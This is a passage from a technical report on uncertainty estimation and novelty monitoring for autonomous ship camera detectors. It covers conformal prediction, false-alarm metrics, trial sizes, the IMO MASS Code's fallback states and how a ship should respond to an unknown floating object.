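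Some newer methods adjust the confidence to the input. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) calibrates a three-dimensional object detector for road scenes using how common each object's features were in the calibration data. It reports better calibration than dropout-style sampling and ordinary corrections, in normal conditions and with artificially damaged sensor data. No comparable test on a ship's camera has shown whether this works with waves and glitter.

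### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a list of possible labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. For a classifier, it works as follows:

1. Run the network on n labelled objects that were not in the training set.
2. Give each object the score s = 1 − p(correct class).
3. Choose an acceptable error rate α, and let q be the score at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ when the scores are in ascending order.
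4. On board, list every class k for which 1 − p(k) is at most q.

Suppose there are 99 calibration objects and α is 10%, so q is the 90th score. If q is 0.70, the list includes every class with a probability of at least 30%. A blurred object with 55% for boat and 40% for buoy gets both labels. The guarantee is

P(the correct class is on the list) ≥ 1 − α

This guarantee holds however bad the network is, although a bad network produces longer lists. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee holds on average over the calibration data and the new case. The list could therefore be right 98% of the time for ships and 60% for buoys and still meet the target. *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (2024) obtains a guarantee for each class by calibrating the classes separately, which requires enough examples of each.

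With a small calibration set, the actual coverage, meaning the share of cases in which the list contains the right answer, can fall further from the target. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) gives the distribution of this coverage. For a target of 90%, its standard deviation across calibration sets is about 3 percentage points with 99 objects per set and about 1 point with 999.

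The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the new object could just as well have been one of the calibration objects. An object on a December night is not exchangeable with objects from July afternoons. Suppose the correct class scores at least 30%, and so makes the list, in 90% of cases in clear weather but only 65% in fog. Nothing in the output would show that the guarantee no longer holds in fog. Successive video frames are another problem, because 99 frames of one boat contain far less information than 99 different boats.

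The container breaks the assumption in a different way. With "buoy" at 86% and every other class below 30%, the list contains only "buoy". A short list normally indicates certainty, but here the correct answer was not among the classes the detector could choose from.

Conformal prediction can add a margin to a detector's boxes so that an enlarged box contains the whole object with a chosen probability. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023) describes this for railway signals. In a related test with a 90% target, *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023) found that the original boxes fully covered only 10.6% of detected signals, compared with 92.1% after adding a fixed margin. Such a margin could help a planner keep clear of the far end of a ship. But it applies only to objects the detector has found, so if the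 detector misses half of all objects, boxes enlarged to meet the 90% target fully cover only about 45% of the total.

Liu and Mohanty (2025) applied conformal prediction to road images in normal and adverse weather. They found the coverage dependable for segmentation but harder to achieve for object detection.

The closest maritime test uses satellite images. *Adaptive uncertainty quantification for maritime classification under cloud cover in satellite imagery* (2026) adjusts the temperature in temperature scaling to the predicted cloud cover, then applies one conformal threshold to all images. On images of ships with artificial clouds, its lists of possible classes were on average 6% to 7% shorter than those from standard conformal prediction, while coverage stayed within 0.1 points. A ship's camera could use measured visibility in the same way, but this would require labelled images from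 each level of visibility and would help only in conditions that the calibration set includes.

### Using uncertainty to monitor the design domain

Jungbauer, of the German company TKMS ATLAS ELEKTRONIK, proposes using both kinds of uncertainty to monitor an autonomous ship's operational design domain, the conditions in which its perception system is designed to work. The proposal follows a guideline from the classification society DNV. If uncertainty about a detected object rises, the path planner either widens its safety margins or triggers a minimum risk condition, a safer state the ship enters when normal operation cannot continue.

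The proposal also covers the design stage. Engineers often use a fault tree to trace an accident back to its possible causes, but a neural network has no obvious parts to put in the tree. Jungbauer suggests using explanation methods to find specific weaknesses, such as a network that recognises ships by the texture of the water instead of by their hulls. This could show, before the voyage, where to expect high uncertainty.

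Jungbauer claims that the uncertainty measures can robustly detect situations outside the training data, but the summary gives no error rates, dataset or vessel. The SHIPS results suggest some caution about this claim. The planner also responds only to detected objects, so it would not widen any margin for a container that the detector had confidently classified as background. Water segmentation or another method that does not depend on the detector's boxes would have to find the container first.

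## How are false alarms and missed novelties measured?

A monitor can fail by raising an alarm when nothing is new or by missing an unfamiliar obstacle, such as a floating container, in the ship's path. Ship operators need to know how many false alarms to expect per hour and what share of encounters with such obstacles the monitor will miss. Most research papers instead report scores on a fixed set of test images, and a monitor can score very well on these but still be useless on a ship's bridge.

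### What the usual scores leave out

AUROC is the share of random pairs of one novel and one familiar image in which the novel image gets the higher anomaly score. It doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is convenient for comparing methods. But anyone using a detector that produces these scores in practice has to choose a threshold, as *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios* (2024) notes.

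In an invented example, the scores of normal and novel images follow two bell curves of equal width, with averages 2.5 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of 96%. The table shows how the monitor performs at five thresholds if it checks one image per second.

| Novel images caught | Normal images flagged | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 706 |
| 77% | 4% | 144 |
| 57% | 1% | 36 |
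| 17% | 0.028% | 1 |
| 2% | 0.00028% | 0.01 |

At one false alarm per hour, the monitor catches only 17% of the novel images. AUROC does not reflect this because it gives equal weight to all false-alarm rates, most of which are far too high for a ship. *GOLD* (2025) also warns that AUROC can be too optimistic when novel cases are rare.

The false-positive rate at 95% detection, or FPR95, is the 20% in the top row. It at least refers to one threshold, but a ship could not use that threshold if it produced 706 false alarms an hour. FPR95 does not show how many novel images the monitor would catch at a threshold with a tolerable number of false alarms.

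FPR95 also has two opposite meanings. In *Open-World Panoptic Segmentation* (2024), it is the share of normal pixels that a method wrongly marks as anomalous when it catches 95% of the anomalous ones. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), it is the share of novel images that pass as familiar when the method accepts 95% of the familiar ones. On a ship, the first is a false-alarm rate and the second is a miss rate. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey, uses the second definition but describes the result as a tendency towards false alarms. The best version of the network that Becktor and colleagues tested on ship images had a false-alarm rate of 39% and a miss rate of 31%.

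Average precision takes account of the share of alarms that are real. Researchers calculate it by lowering the threshold step by step and averaging the precision at each level of recall. Ferreira and colleagues prefer it to AUROC when one class is much rarer than the other. However, it depends on the proportion of novel images in the test set, which may be very different from the proportion at sea.

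A monitor's precision can fall sharply when anomalies are rarer. When Christensen and colleagues tested a scene monitor, one image in 11 showed an anomaly, and 10 of the monitor's 14 alarms were real, a precision of 71%. If only one image in 10,000 showed an anomaly, the same monitor would raise about 400 false alarms for each real one.

When researchers calculate these scores from pixels, near objects dominate the result. The container covers 36 times as many pixels at 50 metres as at 300 metres, so it counts 36 times as much at 50 metres, even though the ship has more time to turn at 300 metres. *Perspective Aware Road Obstacle Detection* (2022) therefore argues for counting each obstacle equally, whatever its distance or size in the image.

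### From images to hours

To convert a per-image rate into an hourly one, multiply it by the number of images per hour:

false alarms per hour = 3,600 × images per second × share of normal images flagged

For the monitor that Christensen and colleagues tested, a false-alarm rate of 4% of images gives 72 to 144 false alarms per hour at 0.5 to 1 image per second. A faster monitor with the same rate would raise more, but many would have the same cause. If a patch of glitter triggers false alarms on ten images in a row, an operator would probably experience one long alarm. A useful test report would therefore give the number of separate alarms per hour and the share of time spent in alarm, as well as the share of images flagged.

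A rate of 72 to 144 alarms an hour is high for a ship. Lloyd's Register analysed more than 40 million alarm events from 11 vessels for *Effective alarm management in the maritime industry* (2026). Fewer than half of the vessels met industrial guidelines that recommend fewer than 30 alarms an hour, according to Marine Link's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea* (2026). Some cruise ships had up to 2,600 alarms a day, and the camera monitor alone would add 1,728 to 3,456 a day.

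The benchmark applies to all alarms together, so a new monitor could add only as many alarms as the existing systems leave room for. *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (Schliemann-Haug, 2024) reports how many alarms observers counted by hand on the bridges of two modern passenger ships of the same design, both in calm seas and good visibility. The observers recorded the Menorca and Gibraltar passages on the same ship.

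| Passage | Duration | Bridge alarms | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menorca to Mallorca | 15 h 49 min | 352 | 22 |
| La Palma to Tenerife | 15 h 42 min | 105 | 7 |
| Strait of Gibraltar, at night | 2 h 41 min | 163 | 61 |

On the way to Mallorca, the bridge had room for about eight more alarms an hour on average, but none in the busiest hour, when it had 56. Alarms were most frequent near ports and in busy waters, where the officers most needed to concentrate. A camera monitor might well add to these peaks, because harbours are full of unfamiliar objects and reflections.

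Three passages on two ships are too few to say what is typical, but they show how these crews coped with alarms. In the Strait of Gibraltar, the officers mostly looked out of the windows and estimated 50 to 70 alarms, less than half the real number. The captain of the ship with the fewest alarms had ordered more relaxed settings. Marine Link describes crews that silence alarms without acknowledging them or physically bypass the alarm circuits. If a crew did that to a camera monitor, the monitor would miss every novel object, however well it had performed in tests.

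The benchmark may even be too lenient for camera alarms, because someone has to look at an image each time. If that takes 30 seconds, 72 alarms an hour take 36 minutes to check, and 144 take 72 minutes, which is more than one person can do. Christensen and colleagues' study of taking over control asked participants to imagine being in charge of ten ferries. With this monitor on all ten, a false alarm would arrive every 2.5 to 5 seconds.

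Reducing the number of alarms may not require a better model. Lloyd's Register found that dealing with the ten most frequent alarms could cut the total by nearly 40%, according to Marine Link. On one cruise ship, the crew almost halved the number of alarms in six months by replacing faulty sensors, correcting valves and adjusting existing systems. A camera monitor's false alarms could also have recurring causes, such as a dirty lens or a particular crane in the home port, so the cause of each one is worth recording.

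### Waiting for several alarms in a row

A common way to reduce false alarms is to alert the operator only after several images in a row trigger the monitor. If 4% of normal images trigger it and the images are independent, the chance that any given three in a row all trigger it is 0.04³, or 0.0064%. At one image per second, this gives about 0.23 false alarms per hour, or roughly one every four hours.

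But successive images are not independent. Glitter that triggers the monitor now will probably still be there a second later, and fog can last for hours. Suppose that 4% of images still trigger the monitor overall, but after each false alarm there is an 80% chance that the next image triggers it too. The false alarms then come in about 29 runs an hour, averaging five images each. Of these runs, 64% last at least three images, so the operator still gets about 18 false alarms an hour, roughly 80 times as many as the simple calculation gives.

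Waiting for two more images also brings the vessel closer to the obstacle. The wait lasts 2 seconds at one image per second and 4 seconds at half that rate, and a vessel at 10 knots covers 10 to 20 metres in that time. That is acceptable for a container 300 metres ahead, but waves may hide the container in some of the images. If the monitor flags it in 60% of images, independently, the chance of three alarms in any three successive images is only 22%. A rule that requires three alarms in any five successive images would detect it 68% of the time, but would also let through up to 2.2 false alarms an hour, even if the images were independent.

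Evidence from a second sensor, such as a radar echo in the same direction, would help more than another image of the same glitter. Engineers should measure the effect of a confirmation rule on continuous video from real voyages, because multiplying per-image false-alarm rates can give a result that is far too low.

### When novel objects are rare

Even with a low false-alarm rate, most alarms can be false, because a ship seldom meets a dangerous object that is missing from its class list. If this happens once in 500 hours at sea and the monitor detects 95% of these encounters, it raises an average of 0.95 real alarms per 500 hours.

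| False-alarm rate | False alarms in 500 hours | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 144 per hour | 72,000 | 1 in 76,000 |
| 1 per hour | 500 | 1 in 527 |
| 1 per 100 hours | 5 | 1 in 6 |
| 1 per 526 hours | 0.95 | 1 in 2 |

At one false alarm per 100 hours, catching every encounter would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 16.0% to 16.7%. Halving the false-alarm rate instead would raise it to 27.5%.

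The table also leaves out harmless novelties, such as a mat of seaweed or an unusual buoy. An alarm for one of these is correct, because the object is new, but it doesn't help the crew. If the vessel meets one every ten hours and the monitor detects 95% of them too, it raises about 48 such alarms in 500 hours. With one false alarm per 100 hours as well, only one alarm in 56 would concern a dangerous object. A trial should count alarms for harmless novelties separately, because a stricter threshold might not remove them, and the monitor would need some way to judge whether an object matters.

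### Counting encounters instead of images

A ship travelling at 10 knots takes 58 seconds to reach a container 300 metres away, so a monitor that checks one image per second checks 58 images on the way. Suppose one monitor flags every other image from the start, while another flags nothing until the container is 150 metres away and then flags every image. Both miss the container in half of the images. But if the ship needs 200 metres to turn, only the first monitor gives a useful warning.

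Counting images also gives too much weight to long encounters. Suppose a test has ten encounters. In one, the vessel drifts slowly past a raft that appears in 500 images, and the monitor flags them all. In each of the other nine, the vessel passes an object that appears in ten images, and the monitor flags none. The detection rate is 85% per image but only 10% per encounter.

The most useful measurement for each encounter is the ship's distance from the obstacle at the first alarm. The table shows invented results for 20 approaches to a container.

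| Distance at first alarm | Approaches |
|---|---|
| More than 300 m | 8 |
| 200–300 m | 6 |
| 100–200 m | 4 |
| Less than 100 m | 1 |
| No alarm | 1 |

The monitor raised an alarm in 19 of the 20 approaches. For a ship that needs 200 metres to respond, the alarm came too late or not at all in 6 approaches, so the missed-novelty rate is 30%. For a small craft that needs only 100 metres, the rate is 10%. If a developer publishes the distance at which each alarm was raised, operators can work out the rate for their own vessel and speed. The count should include approaches in which waves or haze hid the object, since the ship could still have hit it.

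A monitor can also appear to detect an object by chance. If it flags 4% of images at random, it has a 91% chance of firing at least once in 58 images, even if it cannot detect containers. When a monitor reports positions, an alarm should count as a detection only if it is in the right place. A scene monitor gives no position, so testers should also sail the same track without the container and compare how often the monitor fires.

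### How much a small test can show

A perfect score on ten anomalies is weak evidence that a monitor rarely misses them. If its true detection rate is q, the chance that it catches all ten is q¹⁰. This chance is 2.5% when q is 69%, so 69% is the lower end of a two-sided 95% confidence interval, and the true miss rate could be as high as 31%. The earlier figure of 26% is a one-sided limit, which bounds the miss rate only from above.

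The four false alarms in 100 normal images are compatible with a true rate of between 1% and 10%, or about 40 to 360 false alarms an hour at one image per second. This range assumes that the images are independent, but they came from the Finnish sightseeing boat's 13 days of recording, so many may show the same places in similar light. Christensen and colleagues describe the test as small.

If a test finds no errors at all, there is a simple way to estimate how high the true rate could still be. With a rate of λ false alarms per hour, the chance of none in T hours is exp(−λT), provided they occur independently. This falls to 5% when λT is about 3, which gives the rule of three:

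upper 95% limit on the rate = 3 / T

To support a claim of fewer than one false alarm per 100 hours, a trial needs 300 hours without a false alarm, or 12.5 days of continuous sailing. The same rule applies to misses, counted per encounter instead of per hour, so it takes about 300 encounters without a miss to support a miss rate below 1%. If a false alarm or miss does occur, the trial must run longer to support the same claim.

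| Errors during the trial | Hours for fewer than 1 false alarm per 100 hours | Encounters for a miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 299 |
| 1 | 474 | 473 |
| 2 | 630 | 628 |

A monitor has to be much better than required to have a good chance of passing. If its true rate is one false alarm per 300 hours, a third of the allowed rate, it has only a 37% chance of getting through 300 hours without one. At one per 1,000 hours, the chance is 74%.

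Still images cannot replace such a trial. If a monitor flagged none of 1,000 independent normal images, the rule of three would support a false-alarm rate below 0.3% per image. At one image per second, that could still mean as many as 11 false alarms an hour.

Results from one set of conditions also don't carry over to another. Three hundred quiet hours in July provide little evidence about December, and a single week of fog could contain most of a year's false alarms. An operator who wants separate evidence for five combinations of season and water needs 1,500 hours of trials. Similarly, 300 approaches to the same container on one calm day provide much less evidence than 300 encounters with different objects. If the monitor's success depends mainly on the type of object, 30 approaches to each of ten objects might provide little more evidence than ten independent encounters.

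### Where the novel objects come from

Few vessels will meet 300 unknown objects by chance during a trial, so researchers have to find or create them. To do this, they can withhold a class from training, edit images or place real objects in the water, but each method has its own bias.

Ferreira and colleagues describe two ways to withhold classes. Researchers can split one dataset so that some classes appear only in the test, or they can train on one dataset and take the novel objects from another. Splitting keeps the camera and the waters the same, as in the proposed test with animals from the LaRS dataset. But the withheld objects have to be common enough to have a label, so they may be easier to detect than a truly rare object. Combining datasets offers more variety, but a monitor can score well by detecting the change of camera rather than the novel objects. Labels can also be ambiguous,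 and Ferreira and colleagues mention a benchmark for which two people independently checked which images were really novel.

Researchers can test a monitor on almost any object by editing it into an image. Some road benchmarks do this, and *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) says the synthetic objects in StreetHazards and Fishyscapes Static make the anomalies more varied. For ship cameras, an editor can add a container to a storm scene without risk to a crew. But the editor also chooses the container's size and position, and may make it more conspicuous than a real one. The monitor may also react to the editing instead of the container. To check for this, researchers can insert familiar boats in the same way. If the monitor flags those too, it is probably detecting the editing.

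Simulators have similar advantages and can repeat the same approach with and without a monitor, but Ferreira and colleagues warn that simulated scenes often differ greatly from real ones. Waves would be a particular concern at sea, because a monitor that handles simulated foam and glitter may still raise false alarms on real water.

Objects staged at sea have real waterlines, reflections and motion. For their study on taking over control, Christensen and colleagues mounted a diver's flag on a blue buoy in a sheltered harbour basin, though they did not use it to test the monitor. Staging is slow, so a trial is likely to reuse a few objects. Trials also favour good weather, because someone has to put the objects out and recover them. A low miss rate in such a trial may therefore not apply in a storm, when containers can be washed overboard.

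Recordings from ordinary voyages avoid these biases but make misses hard to count. People can check afterwards whether each alarm was real, but if neither the monitor nor the crew noticed an object, the miss goes unrecorded. To find such misses, reviewers would have to watch a random sample of the footage without alarms, and even then they could overlook a low object among the waves.

### Working backwards from collision avoidance

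Some perception errors do not affect what a ship does. Ferreira and colleagues cite three measures of how a monitor affects the whole system: safety gain, residual hazard and availability loss. Suppose a simulated vessel makes 100 approaches and collides in 20 of them without a monitor. With the monitor, it collides in 5 and stops unnecessarily in 12. The safety gain is roughly the 15 collisions avoided, the residual hazard the 5 that remain, and the availability loss the 12 unnecessary stops.

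The same kind of simulation can help decide how good the perception system needs to be. In *Leveraging Collision Avoidance Robustness to Establish Situational Awareness Requirements*, Løvoll, Karolius and colleagues (2025) added random errors to the position of another ship before passing it to a collision-avoidance system. They ran each scenario 1,000 times at each level of error and measured how close the two ships came and how often the system changed its own ship's course by more than 10 degrees. Frequent changes are undesirable because the international collision regulations call for few, clearly visible manoeuvres.

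When the other ship crossed ahead, the average closest distance fell from 358 metres without position errors to about 330 metres once the standard deviation of the error reached 8 metres. When the ships met head-on, the effect was smaller and became noticeable only at errors of about 5 metres. The distance fell from 374 metres to about 365 metres with errors above 15 metres. The own ship also changed course more often as the errors grew, especially in the crossing scenario, where it made about seven large changes even with perfect information. Løvoll and colleagues attribute this to a probable weakness in the collision-avoidance method they chose.

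These results don't yet give a requirement for a real ship. The simulation covered only two scenarios in calm, open water, with one type of ship and errors that weren't based on real sensors. A loss of 28 metres from a passing distance of 358 metres is also small. But the method can show which errors matter. A camera can estimate distance from how far below the horizon an object meets the water. With the lens from the Finnish sightseeing boat, a one-pixel error at 300 metres changes the estimate by about 3 metres if the camera is 20 metres above the water, and by about 30 metres if it is 2 metres above. A small craft without radar or lidar may therefore be unable to meet a limit on position error that a high camera meets easily.

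Løvoll and colleagues reported results only for errors in the position of a ship that the system had already detected. To set limits for a novelty monitor, the simulation would have to hide the container from the collision-avoidance system until the container was a set distance away, then repeat the approach with progressively shorter distances. The shortest distance at which the ship still passed safely would be the minimum acceptable distance for the first alarm. The simulation could also add false objects at different hourly rates and count the needless course changes, which would show how many false alarms the ship could tolerate if it responded to each one automatically.

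## What should the ship do when the monitor fires?

An alarm about the floating container is useful only if the ship has a response ready, and some responses are more dangerous than the container. The international framework for large cargo ships is the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026). The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, adopted the Code in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July.

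The Code is not binding. It applies to cargo ships under chapter I of SOLAS, the main convention on safety at sea. The U.S. Coast Guard gives the lower size limit as 500 gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's internal volume, and the IMO invites governments to apply the Code to smaller ships as far as practicable. The Code does not cover passenger ferries, and the small craft that recorded much of the maritime test footage are far below the size limit.

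### The camera's limits and the ship's limits

In the Code, a single system's operational design domain (ODD) is the range in which it works as intended. The operational envelope (OE) describes what the whole ship can and cannot do, and includes the ODDs of all its relevant systems. Under paragraph 8.3.2.2, an autonomous system should stay within its ODD and be able to detect whether it is doing so. A runtime monitor is an obvious way to give a camera detector that ability.

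A detector may leave its ODD while the ship as a whole can still operate within its OE. Paragraph 8.3.3 treats this as a degraded state. In fog, for example, a ship might lose the use of its camera and continue safely on radar at a lower speed. A ship needs a fallback state only when it leaves the OE.

| State | Meaning in the Code | Example with the container |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded state | A deviation from normal that could lead to a fallback state | The detector cannot name the container, but radar and water segmentation still locate it |
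| Fallback state | A predefined state for a ship that cannot stay within its OE | The ship can no longer find obstacles reliably, so it slows to a set speed and alerts an operator |
| Unsafe state | Outside the OE without being in a fallback state, or beyond the system's capabilities in a way that could directly cause an accident | The ship continues at 10 knots because nothing on board has detected the container |

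The Code provides for an alert when a critical system exceeds its ODD or is about to. But if the monitor misses the container, nothing triggers that alert, and the ship can be in an unsafe state without anyone knowing.

Under paragraph 8.4, designers should define fallback states in advance, including how the ship enters and leaves each one, and should be able to test these steps. A risk assessment should show that each fallback state prevents the situation from getting worse and creates no intolerable risk of its own. Depending on the assessment, the ship may need more than one independent fallback state available at any time. This is sensible because a ship that can only stop has no good response when another ship is close behind.

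A fallback state can be a stop, but elsewhere the Code uses the term for continued operation at a reduced level of performance. If the ship deviates further than its fallback states allow for, it should activate a contingency plan.

### Does an unknown object put the detector outside its domain?

The design documents for a system should describe conditions such as its geographical limits and the maximum wind speed and wave height. For the ship as a whole, IMO also suggests limits on visibility, water depth, darkness and traffic, such as a maximum number of ships within six nautical miles. A ship can measure all of these and compare them with a limit. A limit of "no unknown objects" would not work in the same way, because the ship would have to detect the unknown object to know it had crossed the limit.

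A ship also has less warning of an obstacle than of high waves. Waves usually build up over hours, so the ship can raise an alert before they exceed the limit, whereas a container can emerge from behind a wave between one image and the next.

There is a good case that the container puts the detector outside its ODD. A detector trained on ships, boats and buoys cannot label a container correctly, and its developers may never have tested how it responds to one, so it is not operating as intended. If only wind, waves and visibility defined the ODD, the detector would be within it on any calm, clear day, even while labelling the container "buoy" with high confidence. The check in paragraph 8.3.2.2 would then be a poor test of whether the ship can rely on its camera.

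On the other hand, floating debris is an ordinary hazard at sea, and a navigation system that cannot cope with it is not fit for open water. If every unlisted object put the detector outside its ODD, the detector would leave its ODD whenever the ship passed a mat of seaweed. A developer could also dismiss any collision with an unlisted object as a failure outside the design conditions, which would make the claim that the system is safe within its ODD true almost by definition.

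Giving each function its own ODD would resolve most of this conflict, and the Code allows it. The function that names objects would have a short list of classes, and the container would be outside its ODD. The function that finds obstacles would have to cover objects of any kind above a stated size, within a stated distance and up to a stated wave height. For example, its ODD might include any solid object at least 6 metres long and 1 metre above the water, at up to 300 metres, in waves of up to 1.5 metres. Engineers could use containers, logs and rafts to test whether the function works under those conditions.

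An alarm about a single object would then usually indicate a degraded state, because the ship has located the object but not identified it. An alarm about the whole scene could be more serious, since smoke or an unfamiliar harbour may also impair obstacle detection. This is one interpretation of the Code, but it fits the approval process, in which the test plan should consider "incorrect and unexpected inputs".

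### What IMO has still to decide

IMO plans an experience-building phase, in which governments and companies report how the Code works in practice. As of October 2026, its Maritime Safety Committee has not settled the framework. According to Infomarine's *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first ever MASS Code*, the Committee developed a draft in May and will take it further in December. IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) lists the next session for 14 to 18 December.

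IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* describes proposals from Japan for a standard feedback form, from South Korea for a three-stage plan, and from the industry association One Sea for standardised data collection with strict deadlines. Some delegations stressed that reporting should not be too burdensome. For novelty monitors, a useful report would include the distance at the first alarm, its cause, the ship's response and any danger the response created.

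Ships may also need to keep their data for longer than the Code's minimum of 30 days, or 720 hours. If a ship met a dangerous unknown object once in 500 hours at sea, as in the earlier example, 30 days of continuous sailing would include only one or two encounters.

IMO expects a mandatory code by 1 July 2030, in force from 1 January 2032 (*New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026). According to DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026), the Maritime Safety Committee may have to revise this timetable and can adopt the code before the experience-building phase is complete. Binding rules could therefore arrive before there is much evidence about how ships handle unknown objects.

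### Fallback states and minimum risk conditions

Older documents use the term "minimum risk condition" (MRC) for a similar idea, and the term also appears in Jungbauer's proposal. *Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS* (Øie, Norstein and Johnsrud, 2020) applies it to ships that cannot operate normally because of technical failure or human error. The study, written at DNV GL (now DNV) for the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA), concerns three identical unmanned ships supervised from shore by one bridge operator and one engine operator.

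Fallback states and MRCs overlap, but designers identify them in different ways. A ship enters a fallback state when it can't stay within its OE, so designers must first define the OE. Øie and colleagues start from possible failures and recommend an MRC for every critical system failure or external event that could become unacceptably dangerous. A drifting container could be such an event even if the ship is still within its OE.

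They also recommend that a critical event on one ship should automatically send the rest of the fleet into an MRC, and that the shore centre should have a button that puts every ship into an MRC. This makes sense if the operators have to give one ship their full attention. But if a novelty alarm counted as a critical event and each of the three ships raised one false alarm per 100 hours, each ship would enter an MRC three times per 100 hours instead of once. An unknown object on one ship's camera should therefore not trigger the fleet response by itself.

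The study's main concern is an object that the system misses, because the system then raises no alarm. The operators may also miss the object because they are watching three ships, and an MRC doesn't help because nothing triggers it. These findings come from a two-day expert workshop and a fault-tree analysis, so they identify plausible failures but don't measure how often they occur.

### Slow down, steer or stop?

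The ship should always start by alerting an operator, saving the images and recording what it does next. The Code recommends no more than one alert per situation where practicable, so 58 flagged images of the same container should produce one alert. The alert should also help the operator understand the consequences and choose an action. "Unknown object, 300 metres, dead ahead, 58 seconds" would do this much better than "Anomaly score 0.80".

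A picture also matters, because the object may be a life raft. Steering around it would avoid a collision but leave people in the water. Under the Code, the ship should have a plan that enables its master to help people in distress, but the master can follow that plan only if someone identifies the raft.

The ship can then check the object with another sensor, such as radar. A low container may give only a weak echo among waves, so a missing echo should not cancel the alarm. The ship should start to respond while it checks.

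Suppose the ship needs 400 metres to stop from 10 knots and slows at a constant rate. If it starts braking when the container is 300 metres ahead, it will still hit the container after 78 seconds, at 5 knots. Braking delays the collision by 20 seconds and reduces the ship's kinetic energy at impact to a quarter of its value at 10 knots.

A turn works better. If the ship has changed course by 15 degrees when the container is still 200 metres ahead, its path will pass about 54 metres to one side. For a ship 16 metres wide and a container 6 metres long, this leaves a gap of about 43 metres. The ship has to react and turn within the first 100 metres, or about 19 seconds, so it can't wait long for a second sensor or an operator.

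A turn to avoid a collision must not create a worse danger. Under the Code, avoiding action should not put the ship, other ships or the marine environment at intolerable risk. The ship must also follow the international collision regulations, which apply to both autonomous and conventional ships.

Rule 6 of the collision regulations requires every vessel to keep to a safe speed, at which it can avoid a collision and stop within a distance suited to the conditions. Rule 19 applies this to restricted visibility and requires a power-driven vessel to have its engines ready to manoeuvre at once. If the crew hears another vessel's fog signal from ahead, the ship must normally slow to the minimum speed at which it can hold its course, and stop if necessary. These duties apply with or without an alarm, so a ship in fog must already be at a safe speed when its monitor fires.

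The distance at which the monitor usually fires can help to determine that speed. The total stopping distance is

d = v·t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t the delay before braking and a the deceleration. The ship in the example has a deceleration of 0.033 metres per second squared. With a delay of 10 seconds, it can stop within 200 metres from about 6.5 knots, and within 100 metres from about 4.4 knots. If its monitor often fires only at 100 metres, the ship can't rely on stopping at any higher speed.

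### Three places, three responses

The best response also depends on where the ship is. The table suggests how a ship or ferry might use each option.

| Response | Open sea | Busy fairway | Harbour ferry crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-check | Use radar while starting to turn | Use radar and the chart, which shows fixed buoys | Use lidar or a second camera at close range |
| Slow down | Usually safe | Slow gradually and keep enough speed to steer | Slow at once, but gently if passengers are standing |
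| Steer clear | Usually the best option | Only with enough room in the channel | Only if no other craft is close |
| Hold position | Seldom useful, and most ships will drift | Last resort | Often the best option for a short time |
| Anchor | Usually impossible because of the depth | Outside the traffic lane, if the ship can get there | If the thrusters fail and there are no cables below |
| Hand over | If the alarm persists or has no clear cause | Early, because traffic leaves less room for error | While the ferry holds position |

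In the open sea, the ship usually has room to turn, and stopping may not keep it away from the container. A high-sided ship can drift faster than a half-submerged container because the ship catches more wind. If the ship stops 300 metres upwind of the container and drifts at 1 knot while the container drifts at half a knot, they will meet in about 19 minutes. A stopped ship may also turn side-on to the waves and roll heavily, which could put its own containers at risk.

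Reports from other ships could warn a ship earlier. According to DNV, the requirement to report lost or drifting containers took effect on 1 January 2026, and the Maritime Safety Committee now encourages governments to request standard reporting forms. A ship could use these reports to avoid an area or watch it more closely. But a container drifting at half a knot moves 12 nautical miles in a day, so an old report gives only a rough position.

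In a busy fairway, the greatest danger may be a collision with a ship following behind. A ship half a nautical mile astern at 10 knots might need 1,000 metres to stop. If the ship ahead stops within 400 metres, the crew behind have only about one minute to notice and start braking. If the ship ahead slows to 5 knots instead, they have about five minutes to start matching its speed. The crew behind could also steer around it, but perhaps not in a narrow channel.

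A ship that stops in a fairway also loses steerage, because a rudder needs water flowing past it. A 1-knot current across the channel would carry the ship to an edge 100 metres away in just over three minutes. The Code recommends that an autonomous ship should be able to anchor automatically or by remote control during a fallback state. Anchoring could prevent a grounding, but a ship anchored in the traffic lane is itself an obstacle. A better approach would be to plan places along the route where the ship can leave the lane before it stops.

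A harbour ferry is slow and often has thrusters that let it stay in one place. If it can stop from 5 knots in 25 metres, stopping for an object 50 metres ahead is a good response, though it may block other traffic while it waits. Thrusters are also dangerous if the unknown object is a swimmer or diver, so the ferry should hold position at a distance from it.

Handing over to a remote operator is useful only if the operator can see something the software has missed. Øie and colleagues point out that remote operators largely depend on the same data as the control system. A person may recognise a container that the detector can't name, but will do no better than the detector if spray hides it from the camera. The ship's first response therefore has to remain safe while the operator works out what is happening.

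### When false alarms make the response dangerous

An unnecessary stop can cause an accident, so a monitor with many false alarms can make a ship less safe even if it catches almost every container. An automatic response reduces accidents only if

f · h < r · q · b

Here f is the number of false alarms per hour, and h is the chance that an unnecessary response causes an accident. The number of dangerous unknown objects per hour is r, q is the share of them that the monitor detects in time, and b is how much the response reduces the chance of a collision with a detected object.

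The table gives the false-alarm rate at which each response would cause as many accidents as it prevents, using the earlier figures of one dangerous unknown object in 500 hours and a 95% detection rate. The values of b and h are invented.

| Automatic response | Reduction in collision risk (b) | Accidents per unnecessary response (h) | Break-even false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 5 percentage points | 1 in 100,000 | 9.5 per hour |
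| Steer clear | 15 percentage points | 1 in 10,000 | 2.9 per hour |
| Stop in the open sea | 15 percentage points | 1 in 1,000 | 1 per 3.5 hours |
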